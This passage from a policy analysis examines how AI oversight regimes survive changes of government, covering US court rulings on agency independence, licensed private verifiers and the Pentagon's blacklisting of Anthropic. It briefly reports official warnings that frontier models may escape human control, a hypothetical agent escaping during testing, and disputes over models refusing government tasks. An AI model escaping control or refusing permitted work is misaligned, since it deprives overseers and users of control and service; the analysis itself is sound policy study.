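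Chinese officials' warnings about losing control of AI have become more urgent. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concern unlawful content, personal data and discrimination. A safety framework issued under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in September 2024 mentioned that AI might escape human control, and a second version a year later discussed this at greater length. In November 2026 an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI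 systems.

These statements are not yet rules, so an agent that escaped during testing would still fall under the 2023 exemption for models not offered to the public. But an official who proposes closing that gap can now quote the party's own journal in support.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Legal form | Change of leadership | Did it survive? | Change in strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Statute | Conservative to liberal president, 2025 | Yes | Looser in practice, with no penalties for at least the first year |
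| Canada | Bill | Trudeau to Carney, same party, 2025 | The bill died, the safety institute survived | No duties ever applied, and the new government wanted lighter ones |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing and a promised bill | Conservative to Labour, 2024; Starmer to Burnham, same party, 2026 | Testing survived, the bill never appeared | Almost none in law |
| European Union | Statute | Same Commission president throughout | Yes | Later dates for high-risk systems, no delay for frontier developers |
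| China | Binding rules from a regulator | None | Yes | Softer rules in 2023, sterner language in 2026 |
| United States | Executive order | Biden to Trump, 2025 | No | Reporting duty ended |

Legal form best explains which oversight regimes survived. The two statutes lasted, while the Canadian bill and the American order did not. However, a law that passes by 260 votes to 1 has support in every party, which may protect it more than its legal form does. The UK AISI has kept its funding under both main parties without a statute.

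Economic pressure explains how strict the rules are better than who is in office does. South Korea's grace period and the EU's later deadlines followed complaints from domestic companies, and China softened its rules for much the same reason. Britain may have left its bill unpublished for fear of offending Washington. These governments range from liberal to conservative to communist, yet all of them loosened or postponed AI rules.

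Which party held office mattered less to AI oversight outside the United States than within it. South Korea kept its AI law after a change of party. Britain's new government promised legislation but produced no bill. Canada's bill died without a change of party. The American case was different because Trump had campaigned on revoking Biden's order, whereas both main parties in South Korea had voted for the law.

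The five foreign cases cannot settle the matter. All five governments loosened their plans, which would happen only 1 time in 32 if each had decided independently and been equally likely to loosen or tighten them. That figure overstates the evidence for a common cause, because the decisions were not independent. All five governments faced pressure from the same American companies and the same race with China, and most faced the same threats from Washington, so the five cases may amount to little more than one observation. The most useful evidence is also missing, because none of the five countries has yet elected a government that campaigned against an AI law already in force.

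## Can an overseer be protected from a change of leadership?

South Korea's AI law outlasted the government that passed it, but a new leader can often replace the officials who carry out a law. For more than a century, the US Congress created agencies whose heads a president could not easily dismiss. The Supreme Court ended that arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, and its reasoning would apply to almost any AI regulator with power to enforce rules.

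### How insulation was meant to work

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police unfair competition. It later gave the agency consumer protection powers, which the FTC has used against companies that make false claims about AI. The agency was designed with three kinds of protection from changes of political leadership.

Removal protection meant that a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so commissioners could vote against the president's wishes and keep their jobs. They served fixed seven-year terms, longer than any one presidential term. With five seats, one term ended about every 17 months, so a president who inherited a hostile majority might have to wait more than a year to change it. No more than three of the five commissioners could come from one party, so the minority could read the files, argue inside the agency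 and object in public.

Some agencies, such as the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also have funding that does not depend on annual votes in Congress. This protects them from lawmakers who would withhold their money in the annual budget, but the consumer bureau's recent history shows that it does not protect them from a president who controls the director or a Congress that changes the law.

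Protection from removal covers whoever holds the office, whether or not they deserve it. The Supreme Court first upheld this protection for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman. Justice Neil Gorsuch writes in his *Slaughter* concurrence that Humphrey's main qualification seems to have been party loyalty. Humphrey also had ties to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated. Franklin Roosevelt fired him in 1933 to replace him with a New Deal supporter. Humphrey had died by the time the Court unanimously ruled the firing unlawful, so the back pay could go only to his estate.

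### The FTC ruling

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 decision. The Supreme Court then overruled that decision, six to three.

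Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. Subordinates therefore use the president's power, and the president answers to voters for what they do. In his view, voters can't fairly hold a president responsible for officials the president can't dismiss. He also relied on the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and on a 1926 ruling that let presidents fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

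In 1935 the Court treated the FTC as an aid to Congress and the courts. Roberts replied that the agency does executive work, because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. An AI regulator that could fine a developer or order it to fix a model would also be doing executive work.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that two other justices joined, argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and leaves the matter to Congress and the president. More than a dozen presidents had accepted dozens of agencies built on the 1935 decision. She also pointed out that the other protections are now much weaker, because a president can get around a limit on party membership by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut short any fixed term. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

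Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this concern. Congress gave independent agencies broad power to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it thought presidents would not control them. It granted those powers by simple majority, but a president could veto a bill to take them back. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit such grants, which would also restrict the powers Congress could give a future AI agency.

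### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day, reached the opposite result for the central bank. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause".

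The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It held that she was entitled to see the evidence and respond before she could be removed, and that judges can review whether a president's stated cause is serious enough. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify firing her.

The majority cited the central bank's history to justify treating it differently from the FTC. The first Congress chartered a national bank free of presidential control in 1791, and a second followed in 1816, because the founders feared political manipulation of the currency. Sotomayor asked in the *Slaughter* dissent why that concern should protect only monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

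The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the central bank as the only exception for now, and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when other agencies claim an exception. An AI regulator has no obvious precedent from that period, so it might struggle to qualify.

### Officials below the top

The Court did not say what happens to "inferior officers", who work under Senate-confirmed officials, or to ordinary civil servants. An 1886 precedent lets Congress protect some inferior officers from removal. But Gillian Metzger of Columbia University told the ABA Journal that the majority's language about removing subordinates at will was "extraordinarily broad".

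The administration has already fired hundreds of lower officials by invoking the president's constitutional powers, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. Two of them, the immigration judges Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, lost in March 2026 before the board that hears federal employees' appeals, which concluded that not even Congress could restrict the president's removal power. In June, the full federal appeals court that reviews the board's decisions agreed to hear their case. A lawyer for the two judges said the government's argument could let a president fire every civil servant at will. In October, a trial judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled that firings of this kind violated both civil service law and the separation of powers, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*.

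These cases matter more for CAISI than *Slaughter* does, because its director never had protection from removal. Collin Burns lost that job after four days. CAISI's testers may have some protection as civil servants. Without it, a new administration could dismiss a biologist for an unwelcome finding about a model.

The government could also weaken their protection without winning in court. Civil service law exempts some policy-related jobs from its safeguards, and Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule extended the exemption to tens of thousands more positions.

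### How much does the ruling change?

Several observers expect enforcement to change more, and more quickly, with each president. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor, Expanding Presidential Removal Power* (2026) predicts faster shifts at agencies such as the National Labor Relations Board. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Affirms Presidential Power To Fire Executive Agency Officials At Will* warns employers of more "flip-flopping".

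The FTC is one of the main federal enforcers on AI because Congress has passed no general AI law. Branch (2026) argues in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that commissioners whom the president can fire at any time have a reason to read the vague words they enforce, such as "unfair" and "deceptive", as the president would. Days after the ruling, the FTC released a policy statement suggesting that its 1914 statute could override some state AI laws, though it conceded that the statute does not expressly do so.

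MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, thinks the ruling was wrong but will change little, because presidents could already name a commission's chair, who sets its priorities. The Federal Communications Commission weakened its media rules under Reagan, imposed net neutrality rules under Obama and repealed them in Trump's first term. Its commissioners were thought to have removal protection throughout. The heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency never had that protection.

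MacCarthy is probably right about an agency's general direction. The FTC's policy statement is weak evidence against him, because Trump had already told the chair to issue one in his December 2025 order. The firings did not change who ran the FTC. The previous chair had resigned within weeks of Trump's inauguration, as is customary, so even without the firings Trump's party would have gained a majority once the Senate confirmed a third Republican.

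The ruling probably matters more for individual decisions, as MacCarthy partly concedes. Suppose a five-member AI commission votes 3–2 to hold back a model. Under the old law, a president who disagreed could demote the chair but could not change the vote. Now the president can fire one of the three and appoint someone who will vote the other way. Commissioners will know this before they vote, so the president may never need to fire anyone.

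A bipartisan board might still help if Congress changed its voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. If action took four of five votes, a president who wanted new restrictions would have to keep at least one member of the other party. But a president who wanted no oversight could fire both minority members, leaving three who could not act. So such rules would do more to protect companies from sudden action than to ensure the public gets oversight.

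### The end of Chevron deference

Judges also have more say than they once did over what agencies may do. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently. This let policy change with the president, as when *Chevron* upheld the Reagan administration's looser reading of a term in clean-air law.

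In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide the best reading of a statute themselves. They may still consider an agency's reasoning. Where Congress has clearly given the agency discretion, they check only that it stayed within its authority and acted reasonably. The Court applied the same principle in *Cook* when it rejected the government's claim that the president alone decides what counts as "cause" for removal.

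The FCC imposed net neutrality rules, repealed them, and restored them under Biden in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, relying on *Loper Bright*, so a later FCC could not restore them simply by reading the statute differently again.

Suppose Congress required developers to report "serious incidents" without defining the term. Under *Chevron*, each administration could have decided whether the term covered break-ins that did no damage. Today a court would decide, and its reading would bind every administration. That makes the rule more stable, but a narrow reading would last until Congress changed the law, even if AI agents became far more dangerous.

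Congress could let an agency define "serious incident" by rule. The agency could then update the definition. A new president's appointees could also weaken it, but only through another rulemaking. Congress would need to word any power to stop a model especially clearly, because the Supreme Court held in 2022 that an agency claiming extraordinary powers must point to clear authorization from Congress.

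### What Congress can write into law

The simplest remaining protection is to put a duty in the statute. If a law said that CAISI "shall test" every model that meets a stated definition, a president who disliked testing would have to persuade Congress to repeal it. Gorsuch's point about vetoes also applies in reverse, because supporters of an existing duty need to hold only one chamber to keep it. But officials could perform the duty badly by running a few easy tests on each model, and a judge would be reluctant to tell them which tests were good enough. A detailed definition of the models to be tested would also go out of date.

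A statute can also set deadlines and specify who may sue when an agency misses them. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets citizens sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to perform a mandatory duty. But a judge usually can't tell a late agency what to decide, and lawsuits take months. If officials had 30 days to test a model and did nothing, the developer could release it long before a court ruled.

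Congress can get around that delay by writing into the law what happens when the government misses a deadline. In 1984 it set dates after which companies could no longer bury certain hazardous wastes untreated, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards first. An AI law could likewise require the developer to hire an accredited outside tester whenever the government missed its deadline. Developers would then lose time and money when the government neglected its testing, so the industry would have a reason to want a working public tester.

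In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop releasing its assessments. If a statute had required a public report within 60 days of each test, following that instruction would have broken the law. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that voters could sue when denied information that a statute entitled them to see. Officials could still classify the important parts, write a summary too vague to be useful, or stop testing and have nothing to publish, so the statute would need to require testing as well.

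Congress could also create its own office to test models and publish the results. The majority in *Slaughter* said that lawmakers may create independent agencies to help with their own work, and it distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. The Government Accountability Office already works for Congress in this way, and its head serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short. A similar testing office could not order a developer to fix anything, and forcing developers to hand over models might count as executive power. The office would also answer to whichever party controlled Congress.

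### States and injured people

No president can fire California's attorney general, so state laws are a backup when federal officials stop enforcing federal law. But states change leaders too, and Congress can override their laws. The FTC's policy statement shows that a federal agency may also try to override them. The FTC's claim to that power looks weak. Branch notes that the Supreme Court has denied agencies any special authority over preemption unless Congress delegates it, and since *Loper Bright*, judges would not defer to the FTC's reading of its own statute. Still, a small developer or a cautious state legislature might give way before a court ruled.

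Private lawsuits depend even less on who is in office. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's records, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence, and a new president could not drop the case. Judges can also order a company to hand over internal documents that no regulator has asked for.

Private lawsuits work poorly for the largest harms. A victim has to prove what the model did and that the developer was careless, and nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Compensation also stops at what the company can pay. A developer with $20 billion in assets and no insurance could cover at most a fifth of a $100 billion disaster, so it would have too little reason to prevent one. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help. Congress can also take away the right to sue, as it did in 2005 for most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products.

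### Licensed private verifiers

Another idea is to move the technical work out of government. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in a 2023 paper. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators that could show they achieved those outcomes. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would audit them and could withdraw their licenses.

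Hadfield and Clark designed their plan mainly to make up for government's lack of expertise and speed, but it also gives some protection from a change of leadership, because a new president can't fire a private company's staff. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, proposes a similar system in response to *Slaughter*. Accredited private testers would measure what models can do and how dangerous they are, and elected officials would decide how to respond. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach. He reports that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills to set up independent verification.

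Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them. Suppose each verifier has an 80% chance of rejecting a dangerous model. A developer that must accept the first result has a 20% chance of getting the model through. If it can try three verifiers and keep the best result, that chance rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³), assuming their judgments are independent. A developer that expects to return every year will also look for a lenient firm from the start. The government could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund.

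Licensed verifiers are still exposed to politics because someone must grant the licenses. Freedman wants the verifiers to report to CAISI, whose leaders answer to the commerce secretary. A new administration could accredit lax firms, drop strict ones or lower the required standard. Officials could also ignore the results. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models even though outsiders had tested the safeguards. Verifiers would be harder to redirect if several states could also license them and the law required them to publish their findings.

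### Should voters be able to change AI policy?

All of these protections make it harder for voters to get what they voted for. Roberts argued that when one person holds power, people know whom to blame and vote out. MacCarthy opposed the ruling but agrees that swings in regulation are part of democracy, and asks whether a president should be unable to deliver the protections he or she campaigned on. Roosevelt's fight with Humphrey is an example of the problem. If Congress had created an independent AI commission in 2025, Trump's appointees could have kept control of it well into the next president's term and blocked stricter rules.

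Sotomayor replies that insulating agencies was itself a democratic choice, since elected members of Congress passed these laws and elected presidents signed them. Voters may reasonably want some decisions to be stable and impartial, and even insulated agencies changed their priorities after elections. Gorsuch, who sided with Roberts, also wrote that electoral accountability cannot be the only safeguard. A presidential election is also a poor way to find out what voters think about AI testing, because they have to express their views on prices, war and immigration with the same vote.

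The democratic case for letting elected leaders control an overseer is strongest for decisions about how much risk to accept. Whether to delay a useful model because it might help a criminal is a question of values, on which a tester's opinion should count for no more than anyone else's. The case is much weaker for test results. Whether a model can write working attack software does not depend on who won the election, and voters can't judge a president's AI policy if the president can hide the evidence.

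Congress could let the president set the limits on risk, within the bounds of the statute, while protecting the testers' jobs and requiring them to publish their results. A president who wanted less testing would then have to ask Congress to change the law, and voters could hold both responsible for the decision.

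## Could a government misuse strong powers over AI companies?

A president who sets the limits on risk needs some power to enforce them, and a leader who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a critic's model. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose strong oversight for this reason. Their argument has four steps:

1. An oversight power passes to every later leader until the legislature repeals it.
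2. Some of those leaders will use it to punish opponents or to control what people can find out.
3. Legislators cannot write a law that gives a power only to leaders who will use it well.
4. They should therefore judge a power by everyone who may come to hold it, including the people they would least like to see in office.

Powers over AI companies can pass to officials with very different aims. In February 2026 Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Biden had used the same law to require AI companies to report to the government.

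Leaders of both parties have also misused regulators. In the 1960s the "fairness doctrine" required American broadcasters to present opposing views on controversial issues, and allies of President Kennedy used it to harass right-wing radio stations with complaints. In 1971 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, wrote a memo on how to use "the available federal machinery" against political enemies. Dean later gave the head of the tax agency a list of people to investigate, but the official, with the Treasury secretary's support, did nothing.

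Even a small chance of misuse adds up over time. If each new president had an 80% chance of using a power well, the chance that three in a row would do so is only about 51%. But legislators can write a power so that it is harder to misuse. The risk therefore depends on how well such limits work, and the best evidence in AI so far comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### The contract and the ultimatum

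The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history, most of it undisputed. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

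That autumn the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

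Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and wrote that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his wording would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

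The formal designations followed on March 3 under two laws, section 3252 from 2010 and section 4713 from 2018. Both let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier from certain contracts. Lawfare, a website on national security law, knew of no domestic company that the government had designated before. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

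### The government's case

The government's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how a country fights, because they answer to voters for military decisions and Anthropic's executives do not. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander would have good reason to reject a supplier that set those terms.

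Officials also worried that Anthropic could build its limits into the model. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and government users had run into refusals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, was using the ordinary commercial version, which blocked some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

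In court, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust. She pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government can stop buying a model it does not trust. That would not fully solve the problem, because contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. Ordinary purchasing rules may address this too, and Judge Lin found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon thought those rules were inadequate.

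### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one for each law. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

She relied partly on the government's words. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in the memo justifying the designation, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for it. The memo was dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The government had also dropped its original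 claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

In her ruling, Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the reason, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system might "fail to engage". He also found that the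 Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

| | California ruling | Appeals ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | To avoid a supplier that refused an essential term |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Serious errors | Harmless, because they would not have changed the decision |
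| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the appeals ruling, wrote that contractors would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, and that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

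On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on November 18, and the court had not decided as of November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

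According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government "only had to win once". Until the court acts, the Pentagon can bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

### Was it misuse?

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may refuse to buy a model that comes with limits it dislikes. The exclusion of Anthropic from contractors' military work is harder to judge, and judges have disagreed about it. The ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic is the clearest misuse, since the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

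The evidence on motive is mixed. The government did not punish Anthropic during its years of arguing for AI safety and acted only after the company refused the clause, which supports the appeals court's reading. But a government that only wanted a different supplier would not have needed an order covering the whole civil service, or a ban that extended to companies' private business.

The Pentagon may also have treated rival companies unequally. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had punished another company for requesting, but the wording may differ in ways that matter to commanders. In an internal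 memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

The administration was divided. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed its blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Other agencies had meanwhile begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

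### Two openings for favoritism

The Pentagon dispute was public, and Anthropic could afford to sue. Favoritism in everyday decisions is much harder to see.

Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models gives officials a say in which "trusted partners" receive a powerful model before the public does, but it states no criteria for choosing them. Early access can be valuable. Suppose two security companies compete to protect hospitals, and only one gets a model that finds software flaws. For a month, it can offer repairs that its rival cannot match. If its owner is a donor to the president, outsiders could not tell whether officials chose the company for its skill or its politics. Some selection is unavoidable, because giving a hacking tool to everyone at once would help attackers, but officials could publish the standards partners must meet and a list of the companies they turned down.

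The other opening for misuse is a July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A government has a fair interest in not paying for slanted answers. The order also says officials should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately, and it lets companies meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model.

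But someone has to decide what counts as neutral. The order's main example of a harmful ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it gives no example from the political right. A later president could keep the same wording and decide that a model that includes climate skeptics' views is not truth-seeking. A company that loses its contract over a breach may have to pay for removing its model, so it has a reason to guess what officials want. Developers often sell versions of the same model to government and private customers, so a change made to please the government could also reach private users.

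### A simple model of inherited powers

Suppose a power produces a benefit *B* under a leader who uses it well and a harm *H* under one who abuses it. If *p* is the chance that the leader will use it well, the power's average value is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. This is positive when *p* exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H*).

If good use of the power brings a benefit *B* of 10 and abuse does a larger harm *H* of 30, the power is worth having only if the chance of good use exceeds 30/40, or 75%. A safeguard, such as a requirement to persuade a judge within a few days, might slow good leaders a little, cutting *B* to 8, and hamper bad ones a lot, cutting *H* to 10. The threshold would then drop to 10/18, or about 56%.

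The safeguard could also help parties that distrust each other agree to grant the power. Suppose each party thinks its own presidents have a 90% chance of using the power well and the other side's have a 30% chance, and expects each side to govern half the time. Both parties then put the average chance at 60%. At that average, both should reject the power without the safeguard and accept it with the safeguard. The power has a higher average value without the safeguard only if the chance of good use is above about 91%.

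The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out several things that matter:

- **The harm of having no power.** The model counts this as zero. If going without the power costs 6, because nobody can stop a dangerous model, the threshold falls from 75% to 60%. With the safeguard it falls to about 22%.
- **Laws that leaders can already abuse.** The Pentagon did not need an AI statute to go after Anthropic. If existing laws already let a bad leader do 20 of the 30 units of harm, the new power adds only 10, and the threshold is 50%.
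- **Harm that lasts.** A leader who controlled what AI models tell voters might use that control to stay in office, so the damage would not end with one term.
- **Fear.** Companies may change what they say or build because a power exists, even if nobody ever uses it.

Powers also differ in how much damage they can do. A duty to report incidents might have a benefit of 4 if used well and a harm of 2 if misused, since a hostile official could demand excessive paperwork or leak what companies send. On those numbers, the duty would be worth having if the chance of good use were above 33%. The case for caution is therefore much stronger for orders that stop a model than for reporting or testing.

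### Which safeguards did the Pentagon dispute test?

The dispute most directly tested the safeguard of limiting a power to a narrow purpose. Congress wrote both laws with sabotage in mind, but only section 3252 limits the risk to acts by "an adversary", and that word helped Anthropic win in California. The looser phrase "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 helped the government win in Washington. An AI law could explicitly bar the government from restricting a company's models because of its speech, politics or bargaining position. It would not have prevented this dispute, which was about military purchasing, unless Congress had also amended the purchasing laws.

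Judicial review worked well in one court and slowly in the other. Judge Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The appeals court refused in April to pause the section 4713 designation, citing an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The appeals court ruled 200 days after the lawsuit began, but the Pentagon had given its staff only 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so even if Anthropic had won, the Pentagon would have had time to replace Claude by then. A right to sue protects a company much better if the government's order cannot take full effect until a judge has reviewed it.

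The law also split authority between several officials, but the Pentagon bypassed this. Its own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief before it used section 3252, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also required the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it had considered, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any. Congress did not ask for more information. Judge Lin treated these failures as grounds for striking down the designation, but only after the fact. Congress could make such steps harder to skip by making orders lapse automatically after, say, 14 days unless the required assessment and notices are complete.

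The Pentagon had no published criteria to apply in its dispute with Anthropic. Neither law sets a technical standard that a supplier can check itself against, and Anthropic learned the Pentagon's detailed reasons only after it had sued. A developer would be in a stronger position if an AI overseer had to name in advance the tests a model must pass and then show which one it failed. A hostile official could still invent a reason, but would also have to invent a test result, which other laboratories could try to reproduce.

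## How far behind the technology do rules fall?

Test criteria that an overseer publishes in advance protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they go out of date. This is one form of the pacing problem, in which law lags behind technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, co-edited a book on the problem in 2011, when the concern was technologies such as nanotechnology.

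David Collingridge, a British scholar, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A much faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because it would still be writing rules before it knew what harm they should prevent.

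Some lawyers think both worries are exaggerated, because old legal principles often apply to new machines. In 1910 a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed and injured him. Under the usual rule, the manufacturer owed a duty of care only to the dealer who had bought the car from it. New York's highest court decided in 1916 that the duty extended to the people who would foreseeably use the car. Congress did not pass a national car safety law until 1966. The Federal Trade Commission's cases over false claims about AI likewise rest on a 1938 ban on deceptive practices.

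Having courts apply general principles works well for harms that are common and that victims can survive. But MacPherson had to be injured first, and he waited almost six years for the ruling. Courts also can't use general principles to inspect a model before its release. Oversight before release needs specific rules, such as which models a law covers and which tests apply, and those details go out of date fastest.

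### From proposal to enforcement in the EU

The April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their purpose and had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they added such duties.

| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act | 19 before |
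| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | 12 |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 20 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin | 32 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 44 |

The whole process took 63 months, but 44 is the fairer figure for frontier AI. Legislating took only 20 of those 44 months. The other 24 were a transition period that legislators chose to give companies and the new AI Office time to prepare. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

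No change of leadership caused this delay, and the later postponement of the high-risk rules did not add to it. The delay even had one advantage, because if the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, the law would have had no specific rules for ChatGPT's developer and the EU would have had to start again.

### How much models improve in the meantime

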